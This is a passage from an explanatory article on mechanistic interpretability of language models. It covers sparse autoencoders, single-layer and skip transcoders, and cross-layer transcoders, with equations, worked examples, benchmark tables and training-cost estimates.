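# Cross-layer transcoders and interpretable replacement models for tracing multi-step computation in language models

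## Background: how a language model computes and why its parts are hard to read

A replacement model is a copy of a language model in which researchers have swapped the parts they find hardest to read, usually the multi-layer perceptrons, for trained components whose units often have a meaning that a person can name. The best-known such component is the cross-layer transcoder, which the AI company Anthropic published in March 2025. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal computation as well as its outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a programmer turning a complicated binary back into readable source code. The comparison is slightly imperfect because a language model never had source code. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers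 until the model predicts well, and whatever method the model learns is stored somewhere in those numbers.

### From tokens to logits

A language model splits text into tokens and predicts the next one. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, which has about 50,000 entries in the models that Elhage and colleagues studied. An embedding matrix, $W_E$, gives each token a vector, which is a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds to it.

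Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention block followed by a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the computation of one layer like this:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{mid}}^{(\ell,t)} = \mathbf{x}_{\text{pre}}^{(\ell,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(\ell,h)}\left(\mathbf{x}_{\text{pre}}^{(\ell,t)};\ \mathbf{x}_{\text{pre}}^{(\ell,1:t)}\right)$$

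$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{pre}}^{(\ell+1,t)} = \mathbf{x}_{\text{mid}}^{(\ell,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(\ell)}\left(\mathbf{x}_{\text{mid}}^{(\ell,t)}\right)$$

Here $\ell$ counts layers, $t$ counts token positions and $h$ counts the attention heads within a layer. The plus signs mean that each block adds to the stream without overwriting it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's embedding and everything that earlier blocks wrote. A block can delete something only by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints of neurons and heads that do this. Layer 3's output is therefore still one term of the sum that layer 20 reads. The direct connection between the two layers is the matrix product of layer 20's input weights and layer 3's output weights, however many layers lie between them. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights.

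After the last layer, an unembedding matrix, $W_U$, turns the stream at the final position into one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. In a model with no layers, the logits are $W_U W_E$ applied to the current token, so the model can at best learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". This direct path from embedding to output also exists in every larger transformer.

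Before each block reads the stream, the model rescales it, a step known as normalisation. The Llama 3 models use a version called RMSNorm, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write as $x_i / \sqrt{\epsilon + \overline{x^2}}$. It divides every entry by the root of the vector's mean square, with a tiny $\epsilon$ to prevent division by zero. The step is nonlinear because the denominator depends on the whole vector. But if one records the denominator on a single prompt and holds it fixed, normalisation becomes multiplication by a constant.

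### Attention: where to look and what to copy

An MLP works on one token position at a time, so it falls to the attention heads to move information from earlier positions to later ones. A head computes a query and a key at every position, using matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$, after a softmax over all the positions up to $i$, gives $A_{ij}$, the share of its attention that position $i$ pays to position $j$. The head also computes a value at each position with a matrix $W_V$, and a last matrix, $W_O$, writes the weighted mixture of values back into the stream:

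$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A = \text{softmax}\left(x^{T} W_Q^{T} W_K\, x\right)$$

$W_Q$ and $W_K$ are used only to compute the attention pattern $A$, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ are used only to compute the information the head moves between positions. Elhage and colleagues therefore distinguish a QK circuit, which determines which positions the head attends to, from an OV circuit, which determines what it copies from them.

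The split between the QK and OV parts causes observable errors. In a one-layer model, a single head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This happens because the QK part links "keep" to "in" and "at", the OV part links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", and neither part depends on all three words at once. Elhage and colleagues found that such errors are common in small models.

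The split also lets us run the model once, record every attention pattern, and run it again with those patterns frozen. A head is normally nonlinear because its pattern $A$ depends on the stream, through the query-key products and the softmax, and multiplies values that also depend on the stream. With the patterns frozen, $A$ is constant and each head is a linear map. In a model with only attention layers, ignoring normalisation, the logits are then a linear function of the tokens, which makes the model much easier to interpret. However, an analysis of the frozen model can't explain why each head attended where it did.

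### MLPs and their neurons

Elhage and colleagues could reverse-engineer their toy models, which had at most two layers and only attention, because they left out the MLPs. They considered this omission a major weakness of their work, and MLPs do hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

An MLP multiplies the stream by a matrix that produces a longer vector, typically four times as long, applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each entry separately, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's own length:

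$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\, \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\, x)$$

Each entry of the long middle vector is a neuron. The simplest choice of $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. A neuron then measures how well the stream matches its row of $W_{\text{in}}$ and, if the match is positive, adds its column of $W_{\text{out}}$, scaled by the match, back to the stream. Newer models such as Llama 3 use a smoother function and an extra multiplication, but this description still roughly applies. Without $\sigma$, the two matrices could be combined into one, and the MLP could no longer respond to one property of the text only when another is present.

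Neurons are the obvious place to look for meaning because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. They therefore can't be freely rotated without changing the model's behavior, which is why researchers call them a privileged basis. By contrast, if we rotated the residual stream and every matrix that touches it to match, the model would behave exactly as before, so there is no reason to expect the stream's individual coordinates to mean anything.

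### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

When researchers looked at neurons, many seemed to respond to unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* describes a famous case from InceptionV1, an early image model, in which a single neuron fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation for why a model's parts are hard to read is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features (properties of the input that it uses) than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced this effect in small ReLU networks trained on synthetic data. When features were often present together, a network with two hidden dimensions represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest.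 When features were sparse (rarely present), it represented more than two, with some interference between them.

Sparsity limits the errors that arise when a model represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, five features can be represented as five arrows of length 1 in a plane, 72 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the reading along its own arrow is 1, the readings along its two neighbours are about 0.31, and the other two are about −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from each reading and applying a ReLU leaves only feature 1. If features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, they partly cancel, so the reading for each is only 0.19, while the reading for feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, is 0.62. The same filter then removes both active features and wrongly keeps feature 2. If features seldom occur together, such errors are rare, and the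 benefit of representing more features outweighs them. Interference can also be much milder in a space with thousands of dimensions, which has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, though people often confuse the two. For example, a layer of two neurons can represent two features at right angles to each other without superposition, but if those features lie at 45 degrees to the neurons, both neurons respond to both features. The research note *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways it can happen. Polysemantic neurons are therefore only indirect evidence of superposition, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class as a hypothesis in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. Whether most neurons are polysemantic is also disputed. In October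 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued from a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B that most neurons have one main function. According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that Cammarata's standard for a single meaning was too loose.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions that cut across neurons, one can try to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train for this purpose. It takes the activation vector $x$ from one point in the language model, expands it into a much longer vector $f$, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from $f$:

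$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

The first term of the loss penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes activity in $f$, so that most entries are zero on any one token, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ act as a dictionary of directions, and the autoencoder describes the model's state as a weighted sum of a few of them, plus whatever it failed to reconstruct. Researchers also call the entries of $f$ features, which is slightly loose because they are only estimates of the features the model uses.

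Although the loss has no term for meaning, researchers have found that the entries are often meaningful. They check this by collecting the texts on which an entry is most active and looking for what the texts share. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied the method with the stated aim of addressing polysemanticity. In another early application, researchers decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including separate features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

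### Why a list of features does not give causes

An SAE lists what the model represents at one point. Suppose now that one has an SAE before an MLP and another after it, and wants to know how much feature A, before, contributes to feature B, after. Feature A writes along a direction $d_A$ and feature B reads along a direction $e_B$. The effect of a small change in A on the input to B, by way of the MLP, is

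$$\frac{\partial b}{\partial a} = \sum_{j} \left(e_B \cdot w_{\text{out},j}\right)\ \sigma'\!\left(w_{\text{in},j} \cdot x\right)\ \left(w_{\text{in},j} \cdot d_A\right)$$

where the sum runs over all the neurons of the MLP, of which a large model has many thousands per layer. The outer two factors are fixed: how strongly A drives neuron $j$, and how strongly B picks up what neuron $j$ writes. The middle factor is the trouble. It is the slope of the nonlinearity at neuron $j$'s present input, and that input depends on everything else in the stream. For a ReLU the slope is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off.

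The effect of one feature on another can depend on the rest of the prompt, even when it passes through only two neurons. Suppose feature A drives both neurons equally, and the first neuron raises feature B by the same amount that the second lowers it. If the rest of the prompt keeps only the first neuron active, A raises B. If it keeps only the second active, A lowers B, and if both are active, the two effects cancel. A therefore has no single connection to B that holds across prompts, and a real SAE feature spreads over so many neurons that one cannot simply list the cases.

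The standard ways to measure the link are to alter A and rerun the model, or to take the gradient, and both give results that hold only for the input tested. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that helps activate a later feature on one input. That single measurement doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether there are inputs where the Polish feature is active and the later one isn't. Averaging over many inputs gives a general figure but loses the results for individual inputs.

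### Circuits, and the idea of a replacement

Researchers want to find circuits. Arora and colleagues define a circuit as a sparse subgraph of the model's computation on a task. The nodes are individual units, such as neurons or SAE features, and the same unit at two token positions counts as two nodes. The edges are directed, and their weights represent causal influence. The circuit's nodes and edges may change with the input.

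A proposed circuit is a claim that one can test. Take the choice between "are" and "is" after "The parents", and let $m$ be the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one. Run the model with every unit outside the circuit $C$ set to its average value over a dataset, and compare the result with that of the whole model $M$ and with that of a model in which every unit is set to its average ($\varnothing$):

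$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(C) - m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M) - m(\varnothing)]}$$

A score of 1 means that the circuit alone performs the task as well as the full model. A companion measure, completeness, is the same ratio for everything outside the circuit. It is 0 for a perfect circuit, because the rest of the model should not be able to perform the task. Both measures evaluate the final output, so a good score does not show that the edges inside the circuit are right.

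Answering the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" involves an intermediate step, Texas, which appears in neither the question nor the answer, Austin. A model might represent Texas before answering, or it might have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin, and its output would be the same. SAEs could show that a Texas feature was active without showing that it contributed to the answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace the MLP neurons with the features of transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. They then freeze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values on the prompt. Everything between one feature and the next is then linear, so the direct effect of an earlier feature on a later one is a single number, and researchers can look for a chain from Dallas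 through Texas to Austin. Any such chain is found in the replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues warn that the original model may use a different mechanism, and they check by intervening on the original model.

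## Transcoders that replace a single layer

The simplest transcoder replaces the MLP of one layer. Others had proposed the idea without exploring it before two groups worked it out in May and June 2024. Dunefsky and colleagues define it like this, where $x$ is the MLP's input:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

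Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is feature $i$'s encoder vector, and the feature is more active the better $x$ matches this vector. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the feature's decoder vector, which the transcoder scales by the activation and adds to its output.

These are almost the equations of a sparse autoencoder. If we train an SAE on the MLP's output, $y = \text{MLP}(x)$, only the input differs:

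| | SAE on the MLP's output | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Input | $y$ | $x$ |
| Encoder | $f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, y + b_{\text{enc}})$ | $z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}})$ |
| Decoder | $\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$ | $\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$ |
| Reconstruction loss | $\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert_2^2$ | $\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert_2^2$ |
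| Sparsity penalty | $\lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$ | $\lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$ |

The SAE therefore starts from the answer and only has to describe it, while the transcoder has to compute it.

A transcoder is itself an MLP, but a much wider one. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, while Dunefsky and colleagues' transcoders had 24,576 features. The nonlinearity in the original MLP was a problem, but Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* that the transcoder's ReLU is acceptable because sparsity makes its units interpretable. SAEs leave the neurons in place between their features, whereas transcoder features replace the neurons, so the nonlinearity is inside a unit that has a meaning.

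### Keeping few features active

Researchers call the average number of features active per token L0. One of Dunefsky and colleagues' transcoders, for the 410-million-parameter model Pythia-410M, had 32,768 features and an L0 of 44. Training can't minimize L0 directly because a count has no useful gradient, so the loss above penalizes the sum of the activations (the L1 norm) instead.

With this substitution, the penalty removes weak features, as intended, but also shrinks strong ones. For a single feature with a decoder vector of length 1 and correct activation $g$, training minimizes $(g - z)^2 + \lambda z$ over the learned activation $z$, and the minimum is at $z = g - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, an activation that should be 1 becomes 0.8, and one that should be 0.2 becomes 0. Ge and colleagues partly corrected this with a second round of training, in which they held the encoder fixed,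 dropped the penalty and let the decoder and the scale of each feature readjust.

The choice of activation function also matters. Suppose the encoder produces the values 3.0, 1.5, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.8 for five features.

- ReLU keeps the first four. Lowering every bias by 1 would remove the two weak ones, but it would also reduce the strong ones to 2.0 and 0.5.
- JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. With a threshold of 1, it gives 3.0 and 1.5. Ameisen and colleagues use this function.
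- TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and zeroes the others. With $K = 1$, only 3.0 remains.

TopK fixes L0 in advance, so there is no $\lambda$ to tune, but every token gets the same number of active features, whether it is a comma or the key word of a difficult question.

### How one feature affects a later one

The main reason to use transcoders is a result that Dunefsky and colleagues derived about pairs of features. Let A be a feature in layer $\ell$ and B a feature in a later layer $\ell'$, at the same token position. B's activation is

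$$z_B = \text{ReLU}\left(e_B \cdot x_{\text{mid}}^{(\ell')} + b_B\right)$$

where $e_B$ is B's encoder vector and $b_B$ its bias. If B is active, the ReLU has no effect and we can drop it. The stream $x_{\text{mid}}^{(\ell')}$ is a sum of everything that earlier blocks wrote, so the share of B's input that comes directly from layer $\ell$'s MLP is $e_B \cdot \text{MLP}^{(\ell)}(x)$. Now replace that MLP with its transcoder, whose output is a sum of decoder vectors $d_j$ scaled by their activations $z_j$:

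$$e_B \cdot \text{MLP}^{(\ell)}(x) \approx \sum_j z_j \left(d_j \cdot e_B\right)$$

A's term is $z_A\,(d_A \cdot e_B)$, where A's activation $z_A$ depends on the input but the inner product of the trained vectors $d_A$ and $e_B$ does not.

For example, suppose that the stream has two dimensions and that $e_B = (1, 2)$ and $b_B = -1$. Three earlier features have the decoder vectors $d_A = (2, 1)$, $d_C = (2, -1)$ and $d_D = (1, -2)$. Their inner products with $e_B$ are 4, 0 and −3, so A promotes B, C has no direct effect on B at any activation, and D suppresses B. On one prompt, A has an activation of 0.5 and D is inactive. B's input is then $0.5 \times 4 - 1 = 1$, and B is active. On another prompt, A is more active, at 1.5, but D has an activation of 2. B's input is then $6 - 6 - 1 = -1$, and B is inactive. The inner products are the same on both prompts, but whether B is active also depends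 on the activations of A and D.

The model normalises the stream before B reads it, so the second factor is not quite the whole fixed part. Dunefsky and colleagues correct for this with a scaling constant that they measure on the prompt. The same constant applies to everything B reads at that position, so it doesn't change which features contribute most. The result covers only A's direct effect on B, and A may also influence B through features in between.

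If A is at an earlier token, an attention head has to carry A's output to B's position. A's contribution through that head is $A_{ts}\, z_A\, (e_B \cdot W_{OV}\, d_A)$, where $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ and $A_{ts}$ is the attention that B's position $t$ pays to A's position $s$. The term in brackets is again fixed, and Dunefsky and colleagues treat $A_{ts}$ as given.

Comparing B's encoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary also shows which tokens would directly activate it. Dunefsky and colleagues call this a de-embedding. For one feature in GPT-2 small's first layer, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so they could tell, without running the model on any text, that the feature responds to mostly Polish surnames.

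### The first experiments

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs on GPT-2 small (120 million parameters), Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. In one layer of each model, they replaced the MLP's output with the transcoder's or SAE's and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. At a given L0, the transcoders did as well as the SAEs or better, and the gap seemed to widen with model size. However, they had tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, and they acknowledge that better-tuned SAEs might have outperformed the transcoders.

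They also mixed 50 random transcoder features with 50 random SAE features from the same layer of Pythia-410M and tried to interpret each one without knowing which kind it was. They judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable, a small difference. But 16 of the interpretable SAE features fired on a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the interpretable transcoder features.

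In a harder test, the researchers tried to work out what a feature responds to from its connections, without seeing the text that activates it. They traced the feature back to its largest contributors, then to the largest contributors to those, and so on. For one feature in GPT-2 small's ninth layer, this led back to features for semicolons, years, surnames and opening parentheses. They correctly guessed that the feature fires on semicolons in citations such as "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)".

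The researchers failed to identify one feature at all, and another feature exposed a flaw in the transcoders. In the original model, this second feature responds to "caught" as a participle, with an activation of 19.97 on "He was caught" and only 0.81 on "He caught the ball". When the researchers replaced all the earlier MLPs with transcoders, the activations were 16.45 and 9.00. The transcoders had mostly lost the distinction, even though the feature looked easy to interpret.

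Dunefsky and colleagues' largest case study was the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", the model has to predict a two-digit number above 37. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already traced this behavior to a few attention heads and late MLPs, including MLP 10, which they studied neuron by neuron. Dunefsky and colleagues ran all 100 prompts of this form and scored the model by the total probability of later years minus the total probability of the rest. They found MLP 10 features that are active for start years in a certain range and raise the logits of the years that follow. An attention head in the previous layer supplies these features with the start year.

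They then kept only the $k$ features of MLP 10's transcoder that varied most across the prompts, and did the same with the MLP's neurons. Below 24 units, the features performed better than the same number of neurons, and a handful of features recovered most of the model's performance. Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply, apparently because it raises the logits of all years about equally. Removing that feature improved the results, but they chose to remove it after seeing the drop. Even without it, the transcoder did not match the original model.

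### Linear computation graphs

Ge and colleagues reached much the same method independently. They trained a transcoder for every MLP in GPT-2 small and SAEs for the attention outputs and word embeddings, so that they could write everything in the residual stream as features plus an error. For a given prompt with fixed attention patterns, each feature $u$ then has the activation

$$a_u = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_{v \to u} k_{v,u}\, a_v\right)$$

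where $v$ runs over the nodes that feed into it and $k_{v,u}$ is the weight of the edge. They call this a linear computation graph. The name refers to the individual edges. Effects that pass through several features aren't linear, because a change can switch a feature in the middle on or off.

Ge and colleagues prove that an output's activation equals the sum of the contributions that reach it from the graph's starting nodes. They can therefore calculate how much of that activation a circuit, or pruned graph, accounts for without running the model again. This also avoids a known problem with deleting parts of a model, where other parts may compensate. But the reconstruction errors are starting nodes too, and Ge and colleagues remove them first because no one can interpret them. A circuit can therefore look complete within the graph and still omit something the model uses.

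By studying features, Ge and colleagues found a difference that earlier studies of attention heads had missed. GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" after both "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" and the version that begins "When John and Mary". The same heads are involved in both, but they found completely different features. If Mary comes second, the model marks her as the name after "and" and later uses that mark to retrieve her. If she comes first, it relies on a feature for the likely main subject of the text. Ge and colleagues describe this interpretation as non-rigorous, and it rests on single examples.

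### Are these the right features?

A transcoder can predict an MLP's output well and have interpretable features even if those features aren't the units the MLP uses. This is hard to check in an ordinary model because the true units are unknown. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, therefore built a small language model whose units are known. It has five layers, was trained on children's stories, and uses a TopK function inside each MLP to let only 8 of 8,192 neurons fire at a time. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer and compared the learned decoder vectors with the vectors the neurons write. The average cosine similarity between each neuron's vector and its closest learned match was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE, where 1 would be perfect recovery.

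This is good evidence that transcoders recover an MLP's units better than SAEs do, although the test favours transcoders. The model's MLP has the same form, width and sparsity as the transcoder, so a perfect copy was possible in principle. The transcoder still reached only 0.709, which is a reason for caution about ordinary models, because their MLPs don't have this form.

### Skip transcoders

A transcoder with few active features has trouble imitating a linear map that acts along many directions at once. A ReLU MLP acts as a single linear map as long as the same neurons stay on, and this map can change the input along hundreds of directions, while a transcoder with 32 active features can respond along at most 32. If an MLP only halved its input, a sparse transcoder would need a great many features to imitate it, and none of them would be interesting.

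Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, add a linear path from input to output to do this work:

$$f(x) = W_2\, \text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\, x + b_2$$

Skip transcoders start training with $W_2$ and $W_{\text{skip}}$ at zero and $b_2$ at the MLP's average output. Training then fits the linear path and the features together, so the features only have to model the part of the MLP's output that a linear map can't.

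They compared the three designs on two measures. The first is the percentage increase in the model's loss when the trained component replaces the MLP's output. The second is a fuzzing score, for which a language model writes an explanation of a feature and a scorer uses the explanation to judge whether the highlighted words in a text activate the feature. A dash marks a combination they did not report.

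| Model | $K$ | Loss increase, %: SAE | Transcoder | Skip | Fuzzing, %: SAE | Transcoder | Skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 | 74.6 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.59 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 86.9 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 0.49 | – | 0.43 | 78.4 | – | 89.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 1.50 | – | 1.00 | 77.2 | – | 85.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 1.60 | – | 0.53 | 80.5 | – | 84.6 |

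Skip transcoders beat SAEs on both measures in every model. Plain transcoders were easier to interpret than SAEs but damaged the model more, which conflicts with what Dunefsky and colleagues found. That result is hard to weigh because the comparison covers one small model, and the plain transcoder strangely got worse with twice as many active features. In an image generator, *DifFRACT* (2026) found plain transcoders comparable to SAEs or modestly better at the same L0.

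The fuzzing score covers only the sparse features, so it doesn't measure whether anyone can interpret $W_{\text{skip}}$, the part responsible for the gain in accuracy. This matters for circuits because an earlier feature can now affect a later one through the skip paths of all the layers between them, and those paths, though linear, have no named units. Paulo and colleagues expected skip transcoders to be better for finding circuits because of their lower error, but they did not test this.

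### One concept in many layers

To trace a whole computation, researchers train a separate transcoder for every MLP. These per-layer transcoders (PLTs) remain in use. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses PLTs with 163,840 features each for the Qwen-3 models, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains PLTs for Gemma-3-4b-it, which also processes images.

Training each transcoder separately produces duplicate features when several MLPs in a row do similar work. Suppose one layer detects Copenhagen and writes a Copenhagen direction to the residual stream, and the next six layers each strengthen it. Every transcoder has to reproduce its own MLP's contribution, so each one learns its own Copenhagen feature. Ameisen and colleagues saw this on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", where per-layer transcoders produced a length-7 path consisting entirely of Copenhagen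 features. Paulo and colleagues had hoped for less duplication, citing evidence that SAEs trained on neighbouring MLPs learn separate sets of features.

A reader has to inspect all of these features to learn that the model is still representing Copenhagen. The path also breaks if any transcoder along it lacks a Copenhagen feature. Even when no feature is missing, small losses compound. If each step accounts for 90% of the next feature's input, seven steps account for just under half. The repetition may be accurate, since successive layers could well be amplifying the same signal, but it makes the graphs much harder to follow. In Ameisen and colleagues' comparison, the average path from a token to the output had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with features that can write to many layers.

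## Cross-layer transcoders

Per-layer transcoders need a new Copenhagen feature in every layer that strengthens the Copenhagen signal. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can represent this with one feature, because each CLT feature reads the residual stream at a single layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

The design assumes that several layers of a model often compute or maintain one concept together. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) calls this cross-layer superposition. When this happens, a dictionary for any one of those layers captures only part of the concept.

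Normalisation is probably one reason why models write the same direction again in later layers. Additions in unrelated directions make the residual stream longer, so after normalisation a vector that keeps its length makes up a smaller share of what later blocks read. Suppose a Copenhagen vector has length 2 and the stream grows from length 10 to length 40. The vector's share falls from a fifth to a twentieth, and later layers have to add another 6 in the same direction to bring it back to a fifth.

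### The encoder, the decoders and the loss

Let $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ be the residual stream that the MLP of layer $\ell$ reads at one token position, and let $\mathbf{y}^{\ell}$ be that MLP's output. Ameisen and colleagues compute the activations of the layer's features as

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, \mathbf{x}^{\ell}\right)$$

So far this is an ordinary transcoder. The difference is in the reconstruction, which sums over the features of the same layer and all earlier ones:

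$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, \mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

The matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds one decoder vector for each feature in layer $\ell'$, used only at layer $\ell$. In a model with 18 layers, a feature in layer 5 has 14 decoder vectors, one for each layer from 5 to 18. These vectors can point in different directions, but the feature's activation scales them all by the same amount.

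Since features from many layers share the work of reconstructing each MLP, training has to fit all the layers at once. It minimizes the sum of two terms:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} - \mathbf{y}^{\ell} \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c\, \lVert \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

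Here $N$ is the number of features per layer, and $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is the vector formed by concatenating all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, and $c$ sets how quickly it levels off.

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises almost in a straight line from 0 and then flattens out near 1. An input of 0.1 gives 0.10, 1 gives 0.76, and 3 gives 0.995. A strongly active feature therefore adds about $\lambda$ to the penalty, however strong it is. As a result, the penalty roughly counts active features and mostly avoids the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes.

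Without the decoder norm, training could halve every activation and double every decoder vector, which would lower the penalty and leave the output unchanged.

Joining the decoder vectors before taking the norm also lowers the penalty for writing to many layers. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a joined norm of 2, while the four separate norms sum to 4. Critics argue that this lower penalty favors CLTs that skip steps the model takes. Hansen, who trained CLTs for the Qwen3 models, experimented a little with summing the separate norms instead. He saw little change in how the number of active features varied between layers, and $c$ became harder to set because the decoder norms varied more.

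### A two-layer example

Suppose a model has two layers and a two-dimensional residual stream, and we ignore attention and normalisation. On the token "Copenhagen", the first MLP reads (2, 1) and writes (2, 0). The second MLP then reads the sum of these two vectors, (4, 1), and writes (1.5, 3).

Suppose that the CLT has two features, both with a JumpReLU threshold of 0.5:

- Feature A, in layer 1, has the encoder vector (1, 0), so its activation is 2. Its decoder vectors are (1, 0) for layer 1 and (0.5, 1) for layer 2. It writes (2, 0) to the first and (1, 2) to the second.
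- Feature B, in layer 2, has the encoder vector (0.5, −1), so its activation is 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1. Its only decoder vector is (0, 1), and it writes (0, 1).

The reconstruction of the first MLP's output is exact. The reconstruction of the second is (1, 2) + (0, 1) = (1, 3), which misses by (0.5, 0), so the reconstruction loss is 0.25. A's joined decoder vector is (1, 0, 0.5, 1), which has length 1.5, and B's has length 1. With $c = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is

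$$0.1 \times \left[\tanh(1.5 \times 2) + \tanh(1 \times 1)\right] \approx 0.1 \times (0.995 + 0.762) \approx 0.18$$

Two per-layer transcoders can produce the same outputs, but they need a third feature. A keeps its first decoder vector, and the second moves to a new feature, A′, in layer 2. With the encoder vector (0.5, 0), A′ has an activation of 2, the same as A. The penalty rises to 0.1 × (0.964 + 0.977 + 0.762) ≈ 0.27, and the reconstruction does not improve. The circuit also gains a step, because half of the input to A′ comes from A's output.

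The CLT's description is shorter and has a lower loss. But if the second MLP in the real model responds to the first MLP's output, the per-layer description is more accurate, and the loss would not show this.

### What the extra decoders cost

In a CLT, the features of layer 1 need $L$ blocks of decoder weights, those of layer 2 need $L - 1$, and so on, for a total of $L(L+1)/2$. Per-layer transcoders need only $L$. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so its CLT has 351 decoder blocks, compared with 26 for per-layer transcoders. Both designs also need 26 encoder blocks, so at the same number of features, the CLT has about seven times as many parameters. For a model with 80 layers, the ratio would be about 21.

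Ameisen and colleagues estimated what training would cost for two Gemma 2 models, assuming that the hardware (Nvidia's H100 chips) runs at half its peak speed:

| Model | Features | Training tokens | Operations | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | about 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | about 3,844 |

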